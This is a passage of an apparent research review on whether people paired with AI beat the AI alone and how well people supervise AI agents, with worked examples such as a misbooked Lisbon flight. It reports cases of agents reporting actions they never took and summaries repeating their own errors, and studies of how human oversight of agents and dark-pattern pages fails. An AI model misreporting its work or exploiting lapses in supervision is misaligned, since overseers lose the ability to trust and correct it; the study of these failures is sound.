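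The negative result for explanations without feedback is compatible with the October 2026 update, in which explanations were associated with more augmentation, because the two analyses use different baselines. If explanations persuaded people to accept more of everything the stronger AI in the earlier example suggested, raising a from 70 to 80 percent and o from 40 to 60 percent, accuracy would rise from 90.2 to 92.8 percent. That would count as more augmentation, even though people would accept more wrong answers and the pair would still be about 5 points worse than the AI alone.

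The explanations have also changed. Many early ones were highlighted words, whereas a chatbot can write out an argument that contains useful information, as ChatGPT seems to have done for the students in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Some of the extra augmentation in the update may therefore come from explanations that inform people. It may also come from other features of the experiments that used them, since the update's comparison, like the one by Berger and colleagues, was not randomised.

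### Two kinds of help on hard questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports data that can show where a particular pair loses its advantage, which averages over many experiments can't. The researchers gave questions from nine sources to GPT-5-mini and to 420 online workers with experience of checking AI output. The questions included factual searches, long stories, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The researchers left one source out of the main test because the model answered nearly all of its questions correctly.

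The model was right on 68.9 percent of the 952 test questions, and the majority of the people who answered each question were right on 49.9 percent. Both were right on 41.0 percent of the questions and both were wrong on 22.2 percent. Only the model was right on 27.9 percent (m), and only the majority were right on 8.9 percent (h). To beat the model here, people would have to reject its wrong answers more than three times as often as its right ones.

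The researchers first tried letting a computer choose between the model's answer and the people's, based on how confident each was. Perfect choices would have given 77.8 percent accuracy, but the best rule reached only 69.3 percent, 0.4 points above the model alone. The experiment was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. Of the 85 questions that only the people got right, one such rule chose their answer on only nine, because the model was usually fairly confident about the others. On the conversations that might involve deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

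The researchers then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, called subtask delegation, the model split each question into an average of nine parts and answered them. People then answered the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80 percent, about a fifth of them, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The table covers 122 of these questions, 46 of which the model alone got right.

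| Help | Accuracy overall | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the model's top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |
| Model alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

People who saw the model's top two answers were much more accurate than people without help, but only about as accurate as the model alone. They adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. About two thirds of their improvement came from questions the model got right. The 5-point gain on questions it got wrong could be due to chance.

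The inequality explains this tie fairly well. On about 12 percent of the hard questions, individuals without help were right and the model was wrong. On about 21 percent, the model was right and they were wrong. To beat the model, people would have to reject its wrong suggestions about 1.8 times as often as its right ones. The adoption rates above imply that they rejected 39 percent of the wrong suggestions and 23 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 1.7. The calculation is approximate because some people who adopted a suggestion would have given that answer anyway, and the second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

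Subtask delegation gave a lower average accuracy than no help, but results varied greatly by question type. On factual searches, the majority answer was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent without help and 30 percent for the model alone. These questions often require several facts, and people could look up the ones the model flagged as uncertain. On questions about long stories, delegation raised accuracy from 37.5 to 62.5 percent, the same as the model alone. People contributed almost nothing there because the model flagged only 0.5 percent of the subtasks for them.

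Accuracy fell from 50 to 8 percent on graduate-level science, and to zero on conversations that might involve deception. In one of these conversations, a tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Dividing the work can't help if it leaves out the part that needs human judgment. Each type of question had between 4 and 46 examples, so the exact percentages mean little, but getting all 17 deception questions wrong is unlikely to be bad luck.

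Xu and colleagues suggest that subtask delegation carries less risk of overreliance because people don't see the model's answers directly. But by their own description of the interface, people did see the model's proposed answers to the parts. They didn't control the final answer, which the model put together, so its errors could survive even when nobody had accepted them.

The participants were not experts, and other models may make different errors. In an earlier fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), combining people and the AI gave 89.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for people alone. People were only 7 percentage points behind the AI in that study, compared with 19 in the study by Xu and colleagues.

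### Whether beating both is the right standard

If an organisation is free to use the AI alone and all errors are equally bad, complementary performance is a sensible standard. A pair that falls short of it costs more and makes more mistakes than the better of the two would alone. But many organisations keep a person involved because the law requires it, because someone has to answer for the decision, or because they fear a rare disaster.

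When using the AI alone isn't allowed, the choice is between a person with an AI and a person without one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the appropriate measure in such cases. The AI-alone baseline is still useful for measuring how many errors the requirement adds. With the stronger AI in the earlier example, keeping a person in charge adds 4.8 wrong decisions in every 100.

However, augmentation is a very easy standard to meet. If the person in that example accepted all of the AI's advice, accuracy would rise from 70 to 98 percent, but the person would contribute nothing. An organisation that keeps someone for accountability presumably wants that person to do more than take the blame for errors, so it also needs to know how often they stop a wrong decision.

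Average accuracy gives no extra weight to rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 prescriptions and makes 20 minor errors, which cost 100 euros each, and one severe error, which costs 100,000. A pharmacist who reviews its work changes some right answers to wrong ones, so the pair makes 50 minor errors. The AI alone is right 97.9 percent of the time and the pair at most 95 percent, so there is no complementary performance. The 30 extra minor errors cost 3,000 euros, and the review costs another 5,000 at 5 euros per prescription. The review still saves money on average if the pharmacist has more than an 8 percent chance of catching the severe error.

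That is a low threshold compared with the result of Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which people without payment or feedback rejected 20 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers. But the chatbot was wrong half the time, and a pharmacist who sees one severe error in 1,000 prescriptions may be much less alert. A severe error could also be harder to recognise than a wrong answer to a puzzle, or easier if it involves an absurdly large dose. The case for keeping the pharmacist depends on these facts, not on the average accuracy of the pair.

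Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give further reasons not to use complementary performance as the only standard. It is relative, so a bad AI and an unskilled person can achieve it and still make poor decisions. It is averaged over all cases, so a pair could beat both its members overall while making more errors about one group of patients or applicants. It also doesn't measure the time or effort involved, and a one-point gain may not be worthwhile if each decision takes people twice as long. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a procedure is reliable, and reporting the size of the gain together with the effort it took.

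If a person's job is to catch severe errors, a more useful test would be to plant some among ordinary cases and count how many the person catches. It would also have to count how many right answers the person changes, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

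## How delegating an action differs from accepting a judgment

Suppose someone has to be at a conference in Lisbon at nine on Tuesday morning, and a chatbot recommends a flight that lands at noon that day. A traveller who doesn't notice the error has accepted a wrong judgment, but hasn't bought anything yet and will see the arrival time again when booking. An agent given the same task could choose the same flight, enter the traveller's details, pay, and report that the trip is booked, leaving the traveller with a ticket for the wrong flight.

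*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out actions. Most overreliance experiments have tested only advice.

### The argument for carrying the findings over

Many researchers expect findings about advice to apply to agents too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list automation bias and complacency among the reasons why people supervise agents badly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends the worry about over-relying on suggestions to long chains in which agents pass work to other agents. The argument has three premises:

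1. Whether people judge an answer or supervise an agent, they have to notice an error in fluent output.
2. Checking costs effort.
3. Success makes people less vigilant.

People who accept an assistant's wrong answers may also approve its wrong actions, and the two decisions can look the same. An agent that asks "Pay this airline 412 euros?" gives the traveller a single choice to accept or reject, just as an assistant's answer can. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defends experiments with one such choice on the ground that longer interactions are made up of such choices. But the paper also distinguishes its experiments from work in which a person and an AI collaborate over many turns.

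Fluent text can mislead people who supervise agents. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) found in *Plan-Then-Execute* that plausible plans led people to trust agents that were wrong. But an agent's error may not show in its text. "Your trip is booked" reads the same whether the flight lands at eight or at noon, so reading it carefully doesn't help. Actions also leave evidence outside the agent's text, such as the airline's confirmation email. A traveller who opens that email can check the booking without relying on what the agent wrote.

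Checking an agent probably takes more effort than checking an answer, and people delegate to save effort in the first place. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user for whom supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. But an agent's errors may also cost more, since a missed conference can cost hundreds of euros and an error in many online experiments costs a few cents. The extra effort therefore doesn't by itself show that people will check agents less, because checking also has a larger benefit. Larger bonuses made people more careful in the maze experiments, so travellers may take more care with their own money than participants take with film trivia.

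In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, correct answers made people less vigilant only when they learned that the answers had been right. People who use agents get some feedback, but errors they never notice look like successes. If an agent has booked 20 trips and overpaid on four without the traveller realising, its record seems perfect, and the traveller could become less vigilant than the real record justifies.

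Experience may also change how people supervise, not only how much. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users of this coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often. People who approve everything don't necessarily trust the agent more than they used to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving because they are tired or feel pressure to keep moving.

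People will probably miss some wrong actions for the same reasons they miss wrong answers. We can't infer how many from this similarity, because delegation changes what people see, when they see it and what they can still do about it.

### Deciding before there is anything to judge

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a flight can look at the recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, but someone who delegates the booking decides whether to rely on the agent before it has found any flights, based on the kind of task and their past experience.

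Deciding in advance what to delegate lets people avoid errors by keeping tasks that the agent handles badly or where a mistake would be serious. People do seem to distinguish between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, a study of 20 students by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), students' desire to approve the agent's actions averaged 4.65 out of 5 for an email to a professor and 2.50 for a recommendation about internships. But people who decide in advance can't react to a warning sign in a particular answer, because there is no answer yet.

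They also have to say beforehand what they want. If the traveller forgets to mention the nine o'clock start, the agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still book a useless flight. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how people review an agent's work, including some runs in which the agent had faithfully carried out a faulty prompt. A traveller who left out the start time may well overlook it again when reviewing the booking. Choosing what to delegate should therefore reduce undetected errors for people who know the agent's weaknesses and can describe the task fully, but it may increase them for others.

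The traveller usually has no flight of their own in mind either. Guo and colleagues assume in their definition of reliance that people can make their own prediction about each case, and write that reliance is hard to conceive of otherwise. People whose own answer differs from the AI's may take a second look, so people without an answer of their own should miss more errors. Researchers also can't calculate RAIR or RSR without the person's first answer.

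The traveller does have requirements, though, and checking a booking against them is much quicker than searching for flights. A late arrival or a price over 600 euros is easy to catch. Noticing that the agent overlooked a better flight is much harder, because the traveller would have to search for one. Long use of agents could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Someone who hasn't booked a flight for years may not know that 412 euros is too much for this one.

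### Finding one error among many actions

A person judging a single answer knows where any error would be, but an agent booking a trip might take 50 actions, such as entering a date, choosing a filter and confirming a payment, and any of them could be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that step-by-step records of an agent's work were too long to review comfortably, while summaries could hide errors in single steps. Tasks with more steps should therefore have more undetected errors. Some mistakes show up repeatedly, which gives the person more chances to notice them. If the agent enters the wrong date early on, the date appears again beside the fare and on the payment page.

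Even a reliable agent can make a harmful error somewhere in a long task. Let e be the chance of a harmful error in each action, c the share of errors that the person catches in time, and n the number of actions. If the actions are independent, then:

Chance that at least one harmful error gets through = 1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

The table uses a 1 percent chance of error in each action.

| Actions | No checking | Person catches 40% of errors | Person catches 90% of errors |
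|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 26% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 70% | 18% |

With 50 actions and no checking, the chance of a spoiled trip is about 39 percent. Catching 40 percent of the errors lowers it to about 26 percent, a reduction of only a third. The average number of harmful errors per trip falls by the full 40 percent, from 0.5 to 0.3, but some trips have more than one error, and catching one of two still leaves the trip spoiled. With 200 actions, the same checking lowers the chance by only a fifth.

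An error in one action probably changes the chance of an error in others, and catching one error probably changes the chance of catching the next, so independence is unlikely to hold. An agent that misreads the date of a conference will probably book the flight, the hotel and the airport transfer for the wrong day. Suppose it misreads the date on one trip in 20, gets ten of the 50 actions wrong on that trip, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The average error rate is still 1 percent per action, but only 5 percent of trips contain an error. With the same average, the share of trips containing an error could be anywhere from 1 percent, if all 50 actions on those trips are wrong, to 50 percent, if no trip has more than one error.

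Checking may also cluster, as it did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A traveller who catches every error on 40 percent of trips and checks nothing on the rest would let a harmful error through on about 24 percent of all trips, slightly less than the table's figure. The share of errors people catch can also fall during a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more approval prompts. A similar decline during a booking would do the most damage near the end, when payment usually happens.

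The formula also assumes that each harmful error comes from a single action. Harm can instead come from a combination of steps that each look acceptable, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

### Seeing a summary, perhaps too late

The traveller may read only the agent's closing message and never look at the 50 actions. A short message saves time, and it would be enough to reveal the most serious mistakes if it gave the flight times, hotel dates and total price. A message that reads only "Your trip is booked" would not reveal any of them. Even a detailed summary may leave out how the agent worked, for example that it entered a passport number on an unfamiliar website.

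The agent usually writes the summary itself, so it can repeat its own mistake there. If it has misread the conference's start time as 2 p.m., it may report that the flight arrives in time. Users quoted by Mittal and colleagues also describe agents that reported actions they had never taken. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people who looked only at the agent's output rarely caught the error, while those who compared several sources usually did. People who rely on summaries will therefore probably miss more errors, unless the summary shows the relevant facts and takes them from a source other than the agent, such as the airline's booking record.

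A traveller who books a flight by hand on a chatbot's advice may notice a mistake while typing in the dates or reading the payment page. Delegating the booking removes that check, but the consequences of the action can still expose an error later, when the airline sends an email, the bank shows a charge, or the traveller lands too late for a conference. By contrast, few people who accept a chatbot's wrong date for a battle ever find out.

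When an assistant acts before anyone checks, people should eventually discover more of its errors, but fewer in time to prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports with enough information to tell whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. People may be more likely to report serious losses, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. A single rate of undetected errors would not distinguish noticing a wrong flight before payment from noticing it at the airport.

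### When the idea of a correct result changes

Delegated tasks often have no fixed standard of correctness, unlike the questions in most judgment experiments. A traveller may ask for the cheapest flight, see that it leaves at 5:40 in the morning, and decide they would rather pay 30 euros more to leave later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's criteria for a correct result often changed as the agent worked.

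This could increase or decrease the number of undetected errors. Seeing real options can remind people of a forgotten requirement, and they may then catch a booking that breaks it. They may also lower their standards to fit what the agent has done, deciding that arriving at noon is fine because the morning talks looked dull. Experimenters would struggle to distinguish this from a sincere change of mind. They could ask people to write down their requirements first, but that might make people check more carefully.

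People may also object to an action that the agent carried out competently, which Pochampally and colleagues call delegation regret. One student had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. This objection doesn't arise with answers to a puzzle, because nobody needs to authorise an answer. If an agent books a perfect flight when it was only supposed to look for one, an experiment that scores the quality of the booking would count no error.

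### Visible consequences, tests and undo

Errors in delegated work can be easier to catch than wrong judgments, because a failed payment or a crashed program is more noticeable than a false sentence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people using a coding agent readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones. The Lisbon flight is a silent error, since the booking goes through even though the flight arrives too late.

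Tests can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. A simple program could reject any flight that lands after eight on Tuesday and any total above 600 euros. It would be as reliable on the 50th action as on the first, and the traveller would not have to work out their own answer. But the program checks only what someone thought to include. A ticket in the wrong name would pass both tests, and the traveller might then check the booking less carefully because it had passed.

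Being able to undo an action reduces the harm from an error but doesn't make the error easier to find. Free cancellation within 24 hours doesn't help a traveller who discovers a booking mistake a week later. Zhong and colleagues propose a safeguard for files that combines undo with review. The system keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. A travel agent of this kind could reserve a seat and leave the traveller to pay. It could also leave an email to the conference organisers as a draft, since the traveller can't take it back once the organisers have read it.

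*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that easy recovery from mistakes could lead an agent to take less care, much as drivers might take more risks after their cars get better brakes. The person using the agent could also become less careful. Suppose the agent makes a 400-euro mistake on one trip in ten, and the traveller catches half of these mistakes before payment. Without free cancellation, the average loss is 20 euros per trip. Free cancellation recovers the money for 60 percent of the mistakes the traveller misses.

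| What the traveller does once cancellation is free | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Checks as before | 8 euros per trip |
| Stops checking before payment | 16 euros per trip |
| Stops checking and delegates three trips instead of one | 48 euros in total |

Each trip is still safer than it was without free cancellation, but the total loss has more than doubled because the traveller delegates more. Delegating more may still be sensible if the agent saves enough time on the extra trips. The calculation assumes that free cancellation recovers the same share of mistakes after the traveller stops checking before payment, but someone who checks less may also miss the cancellation deadline more often.

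### What the judgment experiments leave unvaried

Experiments on accepting judgments can't show whether people respond to a safety net in this way, because those experiments hardly vary the relevant factors.

The puzzle, film and maze experiments did not compare people who could take back a final answer after seeing its consequences with people who couldn't. In all three, a final answer ended the trial. Reversibility plausibly affects how much people delegate, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that software practitioners consider it when they grant permissions.

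Delegating an action also differs from accepting a judgment in what happens when the participant does nothing. A participant who ignores a chatbot's answer hasn't accepted it, but an agent that doesn't ask for approval will go ahead unless someone stops it. Approval prompts require the participant to decide before the agent acts, though people may come to resent them. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of the agent OpenClaw objected when it asked again about steps they had already approved. Delaying advice, as cognitive forcing can do, is different from stopping an action that would otherwise proceed.

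Judgment experiments also tend to fix how much authority the AI has. The traveller could choose whether to let the agent search, reserve, or pay up to 600 euros. In most of the experiments, the AI could only advise, and where a model did assemble the final answer, the researchers had decided that it would. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closer to studying delegation by comparing which AI advisers people choose to consult, to draft for them and to act on their behalf, but these tasks are hypothetical.

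Watching people use a real agent on different tasks doesn't separate these factors either. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, the email couldn't be unsent, but it also reached another person and had social consequences. The researchers acknowledge this and call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others independently while keeping the stakes constant.

With the travel agent, such an experiment could randomly vary whether people get free cancellation and whether the agent must ask them before it pays. Half of the participants would choose which trips to delegate and how much authority to give the agent, and the researchers would assign both for the other half. The first group would show whether these safeguards make people delegate more, and the second would show whether people check less when the trips and the agent's authority stay the same. Without the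 second group, people who responded to free cancellation by delegating harder trips might seem to have become careless, even if they checked each trip as thoroughly as before.

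## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 had people supervise an agent and recorded which problems they caught. Findings about advice were expected to carry over to agents for three reasons: people have to notice errors in fluent output, checking takes effort, and success makes people less vigilant. Each study is relevant to at least one of these. None of the studies varied whether people could undo the agent's actions, and participants had little of their own to lose.

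### Approving a plan and approving each action

He and colleagues asked 248 online participants to work through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old and weak model. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out with simulated tools for banking, booking and setting alarms. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. A second could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it. A third could do both, and a fourth neither. Participants earned 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result.

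The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

| Task | Agent's plan | No control | Edit the plan | Control each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
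| Planning a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving people made little difference on average because the effect depended on where the agent went wrong. In the currency task, the agent planned both exchanges as one step, but it could take only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. People could fix this only by editing the plan. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit, yet few of those who could edit the plan ended up with both exchanges.

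The plan for the alarms was already correct, and letting people edit it made the result worse. Across the study, participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times, and split steps 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details that the agent needed. The researchers excluded four participants who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which may make editing look less harmful than it was.

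Letting people control each action significantly improved results only for the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could compare that itinerary with the request and reject it. Even so, more than three quarters of those who had this control ended up with the wrong trip.

He and colleagues also measured calibrated trust, defined as trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one. Neither kind of involvement improved it. On the three flawed plans, 3 to 27 percent of each group had calibrated trust, compared with 75 to 97 percent on the good ones.

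These figures are a poor guide to how well people judged the agent, because the researchers asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome but scored the answers against a rating of the plan. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet it worked for 78 percent of the people with no control, so trusting it was mostly justified. The Japan plan counted as good, although it led to a wrong trip 94 percent of the time in the same group. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, since it could not work as written and 80 to 89 percent of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

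The study supports the premise that people have to notice errors in fluent output, and shows that they often fail to. It also shows a limit of reviewing plans. Questions about the plan, like those Ghosh and colleagues tested, would not have exposed the wrong itinerary, because the agent chose it only after the plan was complete.

### A reasonable process with a wrong result

People who review an agent's finished work can check its actions as well as its plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and shows a record of its steps. All participants worked at a large technology company, and eight took part in both of the first two studies.

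In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record that it had put three items in a restaurant's shopping cart, though the cart held only two.

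The aquarium task shows how a reviewer can miss a wrong answer when the agent's process is reasonable. The agent looks up the prices, multiplies the cost of one day's tickets by four and subtracts the cost of the passes. A reviewer who would have taken the same steps may conclude that the answer is right, even if one of the steps produced a wrong number. Suppose that an adult ticket costs 40 dollars, the younger child gets in free, and the passes cost 300 dollars altogether. If the agent guesses 30 dollars for the older child's ticket, it reports a saving of 140 dollars. If the real price is 20 dollars, the family saves only 100 dollars.

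Participants in the second study gave this kind of reason for accepting wrong answers. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others said there was evidence, although they had not looked at all of it. Seeing the agent's process still helped with finding some errors, since a list of steps can make a missing step easier to notice than a badly executed one. One participant noticed that the agent had skipped a requirement to check whether the author of a review had a child.

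The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text describing the answer and the process with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, people recognised that it was wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the list. This fits the idea that focusing on the process encourages people to accept wrong results. But each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which could explain the difference, and each percentage rests on only 23 judgments.

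For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Clicking a requirement took people to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table show counts calculated from the paper's averages.

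| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new interface made people faster when they caught an error (g = −0.65), but it barely changed their accuracy (g = 0.18). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the standard one (g = 0.85).

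This rise in confidence matters because low confidence can be a warning. With the standard interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so they might have rechecked it if the stakes had been higher. With the new interface, this difference disappeared.

The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Such check marks save effort but don't make errors easier to see, unlike the highlighted path in the maze experiments, which visibly went through a wall when it was wrong.

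The study is mainly relevant to the premise that checking takes effort. It suggests that making checks quicker doesn't necessarily lead people to catch more errors. But the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time saved and from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy. The interval for the rise in confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero and is based on only 11 missed errors with each interface. Participants could use a browser to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

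### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Many people who supervise agents check the work, but their checks may not be able to expose the error. In an October 2026 paper, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers work on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each programmer, the agent wrote two correct solutions, two with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a silent defect that passed them. Participants' code had to pass these checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

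The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code, running a test or asking the agent a question.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

One task was to add up each member's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays 50 euros and later gets 50 back, the total should be zero, but the code gives 50, so a test with these two entries exposes the defect. Running the supplied example again might not expose it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

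At two silent-defect tasks per programmer, there would have been 72 tasks, but one had no usable outcome, which left 71. The table tracks these tasks from the agent's first version to a repaired one.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Why others stopped before it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect in the code | 71 | |
| At least one check beyond the required ones | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
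| A check aimed at the task's requirements | 40 | 23 had only general checks, such as rerunning an example |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 had checks for a different problem |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had revealing evidence that the participant misread |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 | 4 had a defect that the participant recognised but didn't fix |

Participants fixed another two defects without following this path, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39 percent. Behavioural oversight was therefore very common, but effective oversight was not. More than half of the 43 failures came from checks too general to show the defect. In terms of the rule for when to check, these participants put in the effort of checking but had little chance of finding the error.

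Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence also hardly varied between tasks of very different difficulty. It was 4.5 for the billing task, where participants caught the defect nine times out of 12, and 4.1 for a class schedule task, where they caught a defect only once in 12.

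Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. They also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

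These results support the premise that people have to notice errors in fluent output, but they also show that people have to do more than notice them. A person can sometimes recognise a chatbot's false claim from memory, while someone reviewing code may first have to think of a situation in which it would fail, then create that situation and interpret the result. The experiment had no group that received only advice, so it can't show whether people miss more errors when an agent does the work.

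### Alertness after a failure

If success makes people less vigilant, a visible failure might restore their vigilance for a while. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people look more closely, and that a single success may end this effect.

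The result is striking, but the evidence is weak because only six people had a correct task in between, and the order of the tasks also affected which defects people saw. The difference remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty, but an adjustment based on so few cases can't correct for much.

Another comparison fits poorly with the explanation that a visible failure briefly raised participants' vigilance. They fixed 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the explanation were right, that rate should have risen on the task after the failure and then returned to about 39 percent. It rose to 50 percent, roughly as expected, but was only 9 percent when the defect followed a correct task. The explanation doesn't account for a rate so far below 39 percent, though chance may account for much of the drop.

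The paper's figures also disagree by one case. Twelve of 24 and one of 11 add up to 13 of 35, or 37 percent, but the paper gives 40 percent for all silent defects that came after a visible failure. One case could change the result noticeably because the smaller group had only 11 tasks.

Feedback between rounds was more clearly linked to performance. After their first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round (10 of 36) to 51 percent in the second (18 of 35). They carried out extra checks on about 91 percent of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second, on 54 percent of tasks compared with 31 percent in the first. Their checks also seem to have become more relevant, though that change could be due to chance.

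Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The feedback may also have revealed what the experiment was about. One participant who had failed an apparently successful task said the feedback suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". People at work rarely know that someone has planted defects for them to find.

Still, the improvement is consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback also changed how much people relied on the AI. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed between the rounds (4.17 and 4.09), so participants got better at finding defects but not at judging whether they had found them.

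### Supervision on manipulative web pages

An agent can also run into a page designed to mislead it or its user. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 web pages, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could approve the agent's actions by letting a recording continue, or object by skipping it.

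Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But the rates they report show an improvement in only 10. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent, and in the other two, people did worse when supervising. About 11 people did each task under each condition, so one person could change a rate by about 9 percentage points.

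Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier test without participants, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 of the pages. On those pages, supervisors could do well by letting the recording play. On the other five, Operator stopped to ask its user for a decision, so these are a better test of the supervisors' judgment.

| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
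|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

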